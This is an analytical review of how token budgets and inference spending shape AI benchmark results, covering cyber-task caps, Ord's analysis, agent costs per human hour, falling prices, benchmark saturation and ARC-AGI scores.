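The direction of this result is much better supported than the 60% figure, because the tasks were becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, says that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate horizons. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low cap. AISI's July estimates use a fitting method that still gives a finite horizon for such a model, but a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the set.

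AISI had deliberately kept the cap low so that it could compare models over time and still see differences between them. But a cap low enough to stop the best models from solving everything may also hide what they can do on long tasks.

A low cap can also exaggerate progress. If the old model needs 3 million tokens for a task and the new one needs 2 million, a cap of 2.5 million makes a modest saving look like a new ability. The direction of the error depends on whether newer models mainly start succeeding at lower budgets or mainly gain more from large ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to start succeeding at lower budgets on all six benchmarks, but their gain from each further tenfold increase in budget grew clearly with release date on only three (the Cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench).

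*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the change between generations. During training, a model learns to use some maximum amount of compute on a task. Tillman argues that early reasoning models gained nothing from tokens beyond that maximum. Some recent models keep improving well past it. Tillman thinks developers began to master this kind of scaling only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check the explanation because they can't see how much compute each task used in training. But if it is right, a cap that was more than enough for one generation may be far too low for the next.

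### What counts as a success

The curves count the best answer in each run, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. A curve therefore can never fall, and it can't show whether a model does worse when it works for too long. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last answer. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. In a small trial, using a language model to pick the best answer from each run recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

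Feedback on correctness makes the scores less realistic for some kinds of work. A programmer can run the tests, but someone with a hard medical or historical question usually has nobody to tell them an answer is wrong. Feedback had the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where answers after the first raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and 9 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination. Feedback had no significant effect on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench, so it can't explain the large gain on FrontierMath.

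The average gain of 12 points amounts to only about one and a half tasks per model, because there are 12 tasks and each is worth more than 8 points. The tasks also come from the public part of the benchmark, and newer models may have been trained on them.

How the tokens are divided matters as well. McFadyen and colleagues calculated what would happen if ten short runs shared the tokens of one long run, with success in any of the ten counting as a success:

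| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (share above the median score) | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Scores on HealthBench, the benchmark with the flattest curve, improved the most with fresh starts, so a plateau in one long run doesn't prove that extra compute is useless. But the right-hand column assumes that someone can tell which of the ten answers is right, and ten independent tries also raise the chance of a lucky correct answer. The newest models gained less from fresh starts, and on FrontierMath three of the six did better with a single long run.

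### How much work to allow, and at what cost

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR's Joel Becker and a co-author argue that many benchmarks give models too small a token budget. They consider a budget adequate if the model can spend tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until the tokens have cost more than a person would for the same task.

The researchers' argument began with a surprising result on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They had expected the performance curves to flatten quickly because the models of the time seemed so weak. Performance within a single attempt did level off, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. Models can see their scores as they work on RE-Bench, so picking the best attempt is easy.

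Their other examples compare the budgets of models and people. In PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce published research, people scored about twice as high as the best model but had four times as long. In WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a task might take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while running a model costs at most a few dollars. Becker and the co-author expect that recent models would do much better with equal spending. This is plausible but remains a prediction, and the HealthBench results suggest otherwise for a single long run.

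Raising the limit may also have no effect by itself, because models may stop before they reach it. McFadyen and colleagues had to prompt their models to continue for this reason. PostTrainBench gives models ten hours to improve another model, and several of them stop after two to four. Longer runs there tend to have better results, though perhaps partly because a model that is making progress has more reason to continue.

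Even AISI's budgets are modest compared with human wages. Paying a programmer for an eight-hour task costs at least $400 at METR's rates. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, a run on a cyber task capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

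Measuring performance across a range of budgets is expensive because it takes many runs. Running one model ten times on each of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks would use 30 billion tokens if every run reached its token cap. On AISI's cyber tasks, the success rate rises by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the last.

AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is so small that hardly any run succeeds, and also when it is so large that hopeless runs waste money, so it is lowest somewhere in between. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a buyer, but it is probably too low for finding the limit of a model's ability, because the rare successes that come late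 in a run are expensive.

Drawing a curve precisely takes even more runs. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied curves in which the budget is the number of answers a model may generate before a checker picks one. Someone who chooses a budget after seeing the whole curve needs error margins that hold at every point at once. For 64 budgets on 100 questions, a simple design needs 192,000 answers to estimate the curve to within about 3 points. Their more efficient method needed 79,133 in a new test on another set of questions. By comparison, McFadyen and colleagues had 1,000 runs per model on a 100-question benchmark.

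Experimenters can save compute by repeating each question fewer times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI program that stops repeating a question once its estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. Those trials used exam questions and writing tasks, not the long tasks that require large budgets. The program also doesn't shorten individual runs, which can use tens of millions of tokens on the hardest tasks. AISI is working on ways to predict performance at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets.

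## Testing whether higher spending explains recent gains

The AI Security Institute found that newer models do better at equal token budgets, and that larger budgets often raise scores further. Published scores mix the two effects, because newer models usually also had larger budgets for each task. Anyone paying for the models needs to know how much of the improvement comes from spending, since inference, unlike training, costs money every time someone uses a model.

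### Splitting the gain from one reasoning model

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that higher spending explains most of the recent gains. Since late 2024, developers have relied on *reinforcement learning* to teach models to reason. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. These models also write much longer answers, so Ord tried to separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of the extra tokens.

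The method needs a reasoning model and its *base model*, the model the developer started from. Ord used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the base model, with test results from Epoch AI. Sonnet 3.7 was tested at several settings that allowed different amounts of thinking. Its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord used this line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with the same number of tokens as the base model. The difference between that estimate and the base model's score is the gain from training. Ord attributed the remaining rise along the line, up to the longest setting, to inference compute.

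On MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, the line passes 6 percentage points above the base model. Sonnet 3.7 could also make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens, which added another 28 points. The total gain is 34 points, and 28/34 is 82%. Ord repeated the calculation for GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions, and for OTIS Mock AIME, an imitation of a maths competition:

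| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens, in points | Gain from more tokens, in points | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The slope of the line also converts a lead in points into an equivalent speedup in tokens. On MATH, the score rose 28 points with 30 times as many tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that slope, a 6-point lead is equivalent to using about twice as many tokens. So the training roughly halved the tokens needed for the old score, and the model then used 30 times as many to reach the new one.

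Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had used the same two models and divided the gain about evenly between training and longer thinking. It credited training with everything that Sonnet 3.7 gained when its extended thinking was off. But even then, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5, so some of that gain came from the extra tokens. Ord's comparison at equal tokens corrects for this. (The two shares aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI converted scores into the training compute that would have produced them.)

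Ord's shares come from only one pair of models, and both Ord and Epoch AI had to assume that Sonnet 3.7 is Sonnet 3.5 with reasoning training added. If Anthropic made other improvements too, some of the gain at equal tokens came from them, and reinforcement learning contributed even less. The share from extra tokens would stay the same.

The straight line is also an approximation, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A curve that flattens near the bottom would be higher than the line at the base model's token count, so it would attribute more of the gain to training. Ord thought this problem was worst on mock AIME, but found that training still accounted for much the smaller share of the gain with any S-shaped curve.

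A more serious limitation, which Ord also pointed out, is that the analysis covers only the step from models without reasoning training to models with it, which developers took in 2024 and early 2025. Most of the progress since then has been from one generation of reasoning models to the next, which the analysis doesn't compare.

Ord has also compared spending on inference with spending on reinforcement learning, using a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reviews that comparison. On a maths competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from around 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference, though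 with those rounded scores it is closer to 4,000. Epoch AI objects that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope, so the comparison is weak evidence about later models.

### The older model with more tokens

Ord's method is a crossed experiment with one result missing. If A is the base model's score on MATH and b is what it would have gained from 30 times as many tokens, the four results are:

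| | Base model's token count | 30 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | A + b (not measured) |
| Reasoning model | A + 6 | A + 34 |

Ord changed the model first and the tokens second, which attributes 6 points of the gain to training and 28 to tokens. In the other order, tokens account for b points, the amount the base model would have gained from the extra tokens, and training accounts for the other 34 − b. Averaging over the two orders, as for the SAT solvers, attributes 41% of the gain to tokens if the base model couldn't have used the extra tokens at all (b = 0), and 82% if it would have gained as much from them as the reasoning model did (b = 28).

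The true value of b probably lies between those extremes, because even a model that can't reason at length can make many attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes experiments that ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best answer. Each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of points to scores between about 20% and 80%. But this method works only where someone can easily check the answers.

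Ord's order is right for the question of who pays, since a user who won't pay for the extra tokens gets only the 6 points. But Ord describes reinforcement learning as mainly a way to make long reasoning productive. If so, most of the 28 points needed both the training and the extra tokens, and training contributed to more than 18% of the improvement.

Sometimes even the gain at equal compute is unknown. OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, while o1 had reached 32%. But the highest setting of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the lowest setting of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that a person would solve for $3. Forethought points out that nobody had published results for the two models at the same cost. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark, so we don't know how much of the rise came from the better model, the tuning or the larger budget.

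### Controlling for cost across many models

Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of spending on many models at once, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted two equations to the scores on each benchmark:

logit(s) = α + βt

logit(s) = α′ + β′t + γ log(cost)

Here, s is the score, t is the time in years, and cost is the price of running the benchmark. The logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each point is harder to gain. β is yearly progress without adjusting for cost, and β′ is yearly progress at constant cost. If rising costs account for much of the progress, β′ is much smaller than β.

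The results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price are:

| Benchmark | Yearly progress | Yearly progress at constant cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher spending, fairly close to Ord's 63%. The figure for SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, is weak evidence because it comes from only 13 data points.

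The two analyses give different figures for mock AIME, 92% and 15%, because Ord followed a single model as it used more tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the market for 19 months. During that time, newer models matched earlier scores for less money. After about three months, a model that cost $0.10 to test scored roughly as well as one that had cost $1.00. Extra spending can therefore account for most of a gain when the gain first appears, but for little of the progress over a longer period.

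Restricting the analysis to models that set a new record changes the result for GPQA Diamond, and controlling for cost then makes no difference. But there were only seven such models, and their cost rose steadily with release date, so the equation can hardly separate the effects of the two. Estimates of progress in training have the same problem.

### What an agent costs per hour of human work

The questions in an exam stay the same size, but *agents*, models that carry out a job over many steps, have been taking on longer tasks. Some of the extra spending must therefore pay for the extra work. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asked whether METR's time horizons had grown because models were spending more per hour of human work. The measure is

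hourly cost = cost of completing a task at the model's 50% horizon / length of that horizon

Hourly cost is the cost of running the model divided by the time a human would take to do the task. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

METR runs each model until its performance has levelled off, and sometimes goes on spending long after that, so Ord worked from a METR chart of each model's horizon against the spending allowed per task rather than from the total bill. A model's horizon at first grows faster than spending, then more slowly, and finally hardly at all. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord called the sweet spot, where the horizon begins to grow more slowly than spending. Ord set the start of the plateau at the point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

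At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with at least $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the plateau, where Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much in total.

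Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He compared the METR trend to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. On this view, agents that set records on METR's tasks would at first be too expensive for ordinary work, and the delay before they became affordable would keep growing.

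Ord acknowledged that this evidence was limited. The chart covered only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR had also based its price estimates for the newer OpenAI models on o1, which was unusually expensive. Since o3 and GPT-5 had both long horizons and high costs, these estimates could have produced much of the pattern.

### Why a later reply found much lower costs

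A later reply to Ord used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. It divided the cost of each successful attempt by what a person would have charged for the same task. On tasks close to a model's 50% horizon, recent frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person. This ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The two analyses differ mainly in what they count as the cost of a task. Ord used the spending limit a model needs to reach a given horizon, while the reply used what the model actually spent. The limit can be much higher. Suppose a model always spends $2 per human hour and has a two-hour horizon because it completes most one-hour tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and a few of the eight-hour tasks. Each eight-hour success costs $16, so under a $4 limit every eight-hour task counts as a failure and the fitted horizon drops below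 two hours. Getting the full two-hour horizon requires a $16 limit, which works out to $8 per hour of horizon, although the model never spent more than $2 per human hour.

The real differences were larger. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method its horizon reaches that range only with a limit of more than $10. Across the models in the reply, Ord's method gave hourly costs between 9 and 64 times the median for successful attempts. An error that varies this much between models could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

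The reply's figure of 3% probably underestimates what a buyer would pay. At any given length, models tend to succeed on the tasks that are cheap for them, and the figure leaves out failed attempts. At the 50% horizon there is about one failure for each success, so if a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success is nearer 6%. For some early reasoning models, failures cost far more than successes. A buyer may also have to pay someone to check the work. None of this would create a rising trend unless it had grown over time, and the ratio still did not rise when failures were included.

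The reply also measured the trend under spending limits. It defined a model's affordable horizon as the longest task the model has at least an even chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. If human labor costs $120 an hour, a limit of 1/32 allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour task. Since 2024, the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under limits of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost, and with no limit.

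This is better evidence than the ratio for successful attempts because it compares old and new models under the same rule. However, the strictest limit excluded some models, and the costs are estimated from total token counts and list prices, assuming that models read about as many tokens as they wrote. METR also used different surrounding software for different models. Even so, those errors would have to change a great deal over time to hide a large slowdown.

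The budget in this test grows with the length of the task, whereas the AI Security Institute's cyber tests used fixed token caps, and raising the cap made the trend steeper. Both results can be right because newer agents need larger budgets for longer tasks but don't seem to need more money per human hour.

### Longer tasks or more spending per hour

Ryan Greenblatt makes this distinction in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model's bill can rise because it does work that would have taken a person longer, or because it spends more on the same amount of human work. Greenblatt would call only the second *inference scaling*. For example, suppose a person charges $120 an hour, and two new models can both do tasks four times as long as an old model could:

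| Model | Task length | Human cost | Model's cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $3 | 2.5% |
| New model A | 4 hours | $480 | $12 | 2.5% |
| New model B | 4 hours | $480 | $120 | 25% |

Both new models have the same horizon and cost more per task than the old one. Model A costs four times as much because the task is four times as long, and its developer could repeat that gain without making the model more expensive relative to a person. Model B costs ten times as much as the old model for each hour the task would take a person. Another tenfold increase would make it two and a half times as expensive as the person.

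Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow roughly in proportion to task length, as a person's does, until the model approaches the limit of its ability. Beyond that point, each further increase in length takes disproportionately more compute. A better model can keep cost proportional for longer tasks. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but the post's charts are only illustrations, based on what Greenblatt calls "fake data". Greenblatt also names the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception, because they probably relied on spending much more on compute relative to human cost.

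The limit on spending also means that higher spending can't drive the trend for long. Raising the cost of an agent from 3% of the human cost to 100% is a 33-fold increase. In one of Greenblatt's examples of poor returns, eight times as much compute doubles the horizon. At that rate, a 33-fold increase would make the horizon about 3.2 times as long. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is about six months of progress, and it is available only once. (Some buyers might pay more than the human price for speed, which would raise the limit.)

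On exams, a model that spends more per question also spends more per unit of human work, because the questions take people no longer to answer. A GPQA Diamond question, for example, takes a person as long today as it did in 2024. By Greenblatt's definition, then, inference scaling accounts for the larger part of each gain in Ord's first analysis and some of the progress on GPQA Diamond that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The evidence that agents have not become more expensive per human hour doesn't refute those findings.

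### What falling prices can show

Even if a gain depends on heavy spending at first, it may not stay expensive. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. This roughly 750-fold fall was unusually fast. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 45-fold.

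If costs fall at the average rate of 13-fold a year, a score that took 30 times as much spending to reach would, after about 16 months, cost only what the old score did. Forethought estimated in January 2025 that o3's 1,000-fold increase in compute on ARC-AGI would take about five years to become affordable, assuming costs fall fourfold a year. At 13-fold a year, it would take less than three.

Ord's first analysis concerns what a gain costs when it first appears, so these falling prices don't refute it. Epoch AI accepts that users may have to pay heavily for new abilities in the short run, and disputes only that the costs stay high. It also objects that Ord's analysis of agents covered only models that were the best available at release, and so left out how quickly cheaper models catch up.

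Whether progress slows on a fixed budget depends on two rates. Suppose that the cost of record-setting runs rises by a factor of g each year, and that the cost of any score already reached falls by a factor of f. A record set T years from now will cost gᵀ times today's budget. It will then take another T × ln g / ln f years for that score to come within the budget. Progress on a fixed budget therefore moves at

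1 / (1 + ln g / ln f)

of the speed of the records. If both factors are 10, it moves at half the speed. Gundlach and colleagues found values of 3 to 18 for g and 5 to 10 for f, which give between about a third and two-thirds. Their equations showed a smaller slowdown for mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, probably because they included cheap models as well as record-setters. The calculation assumes steady rates, but it explains how the same score can become rapidly cheaper while progress on a fixed budget still lags further and further behind the records.

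A budget in dollars also credits models with savings that have nothing to do with better methods. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so that competition should keep profit margins low. They estimated the effect of competition by dividing the rate of progress for closed-weight models, which outsiders can't download, by the rate for open-weight models. To estimate progress in methods, they took the open-weight trend and removed the fall in hardware prices:

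| Yearly fall in the price of a given score | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The remaining factor of about 3 is an estimate of progress in methods, including better training data and smaller models that learned from larger ones. The two benchmarks give similar estimates, which is encouraging, but the 90% confidence intervals run from about 1.4× to nearly 8×. The result also depends on selecting the models with the best combinations of score and price. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted price of a given score on GPQA Diamond rose slightly.

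Profit margins may explain why prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers. A reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidies from investors may account for part of the fall. That would exaggerate the rate only if the subsidy had grown as a share of the cost, because a constant share lowers every price by the same proportion.

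The price per token can rise while the cost of reaching a given score falls. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 generated about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive.

Studies of token prices have found much slower declines than the 13-fold figure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale gave falls of 29% to 59%. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) put the fall at about 70% a year, a factor of 3.3. In both studies, the decline came from new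 models that offered more capability for a similar price, while the prices of existing models hardly fell.

The gap has at least two causes. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest route to each score, whereas Zhu's index covers models across the whole market. A price per token also misses any saving from shorter answers. Zhu tried to calculate the price of a completed task as well, but couldn't tell whether it had fallen, because the token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and didn't show how token use had changed. Zhu therefore didn't claim to have tested the 13-fold estimate.

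Benchmarks may also exaggerate how cheap an ability has become. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, where they are more brittle. The price of using an agent for unfamiliar work may therefore fall later than the price of answering exam questions.

### The comparison each claim needs

Much of the disagreement comes from using one comparison to answer a question that needs another:

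| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| A new model's gain came mainly from more inference compute | Old and new models at both small and large token budgets, including successive reasoning models |
| Longer horizons depend on unsustainable spending | Actual cost divided by human cost near each model's horizon, with failures and checking included |
| Methods improved, whatever happened to prices | Old and new models limited to the same number of operations |
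| High costs are temporary | Cost of the same score over time, on tasks that the cheaper models have not trained on |

Ord's first analysis covers three of the four results needed for the first claim, but for only one pair of models. For the second claim, the records of individual attempts are better evidence than Ord's chart, and they don't show hourly costs rising. The price studies can't settle the third claim, because you can't tell from a price how many operations a model used. The fall in the cost of a given score supports the fourth claim strongly for benchmark questions and more weakly for agents' work.

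As Ord points out, developers could easily run the first comparison themselves. They know which base model each reasoning model came from and can test both at any budget.

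## Judging a claim that a benchmark is saturated

Comparing an old and a new model at the same budget reveals little if both answer almost every question correctly. People then call the benchmark saturated, but they use that word for three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Models score near the ceiling | The best score is close to what a flawless answerer would get |
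| The best models can't be told apart | The gaps between them are no larger than chance would produce |
| Models have stopped improving below the ceiling | Successive releases get about the same score, with room left above it |

A claim that a benchmark is saturated can mean that scores are near the ceiling, that the top models' scores are too close to tell apart, or that scores have stopped improving. Any of these can be true without the others. On a test with 100,000 questions, models at 98% and 99% are both near the ceiling, but the gap between them is far too large to be due to chance. Five models can tie at 60% and all improve after their next update. The ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because some of the official answers may be wrong.

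### A study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 widely used text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are approaching the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. If the top models are tied but not yet close to the ceiling, it calls the benchmark *stagnated*. Reaching human level doesn't count as saturation, because models at that level may still differ from one another.

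Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions. For a test with n questions, they estimate the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance, as

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

and then calculate

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 upwards, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Their examples cover most of the range:

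| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Akhtar and colleagues count nearly half of the benchmarks as saturated because 29 of the 60 had an index of at least 0.7. But the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. It leaves out their distance from the ceiling, because the study uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, so by the study's definition it is probably stagnated.

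The count of 29 also depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The standard error normally has n in the denominator, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would not dominate the results. This treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22. With the normal formula, the index for Math-500 falls from 0.92 to 0.14, even though its one-point gap could still be due to chance. When the researchers made the same change for every benchmark, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their original category out of the five. The study is therefore much better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

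Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend isn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when all the properties were analysed together. A likely reason is that developers keep optimising against the same test, though the data can't establish the cause.

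The other consistent predictor was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the index, since more questions reduce the standard error, but they also reveal smaller differences. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

Akhtar and colleagues did not control for inference compute. They recorded the top five scores on each benchmark but not the tokens, time or money used to produce them, and the scores came from public leaderboards with differing test conditions. Nobody can tell from these data how many of the 29 ties would remain if the five models had the same compute budget, or a smaller one.

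### How the budget can produce each verdict

A score near the ceiling means that some budget was large enough to solve nearly all the problems, but that budget may be more than the answers are worth. Anyone who can spend only a hundredth as much per question may still get a score far below the ceiling.

Large budgets can also create ties. Once a strong model has solved nearly every problem, extra tokens help only the weaker models, which then catch up. Even when models tie well below the maximum score, equal scores can hide a large difference in cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with the older GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines many benchmarks, though Sol costs only about 15% as much per task. A per-task spending limit between the two costs would probably separate them.

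A token cap made progress look slower in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and a low enough cap can make progress appear to stop. Leaderboard rules can have the same effect. One version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and marked unanswered tasks as incorrect. Under such rules, a model that solves every task it reaches but stops after 60% of the tasks scores 60%.

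Faulty grading can also make progress appear to stop, whatever the budget. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail, many have tests that reject working solutions.

### What ARC-AGI scores cost

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, the foundation that runs the benchmark tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles that were not public. The results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

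| o3 setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% | $4,560 |

(These costs are higher than the $3,000 that Forethought used for the high setting, because ARC Prize later recalculated them with the token price of o3-pro.)

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so even the cheaper run, at $26 a puzzle, cost five times as much as a person. The expensive run used 170 times as many tokens and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The cheaper run therefore achieved most of the score, though at a price most buyers would not have paid.

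ARC Prize wrote at the time that the first version of the benchmark was "now saturating". A large combination of low-compute contest programs had also reached 81%, which gave the claim some support. But the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. For people choosing among models they could buy, the benchmark was still far from saturated.

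No one had published runs of o1 and o3 at the same cost, so Forethought could only draw rough trend lines. Based on these, o3 was probably better than o1 at a given cost, but the evidence was not clear enough to confirm it. OpenAI had tuned the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that tuning.

### The second version and its fixed-compute contest

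ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% on it (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These two scores don't show how much of the 93-point rise came from spending. Measuring that would require one model's score at the other's cost per puzzle.

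A contest on the same benchmark comes much closer to a test at equal compute. Entrants submit a program that runs offline on fixed hardware, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allows two answers for each test grid. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that one leading entry had four Nvidia L4 processors for twelve hours. That averages 12 processor-minutes for each of the 240 hidden puzzles.

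| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | Set by the contest's hardware limit |

The 2025 contest figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from ARC Prize. The latest result, by Yi-Chia Chen, comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

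If the hardware limit was the same in both years, the whole 67-point rise happened at equal inference compute. The 2025 cost fits that assumption. At $0.20 each, 240 puzzles cost $48, which works out to a plausible rental price of $1 an hour for each of four processors over twelve hours.

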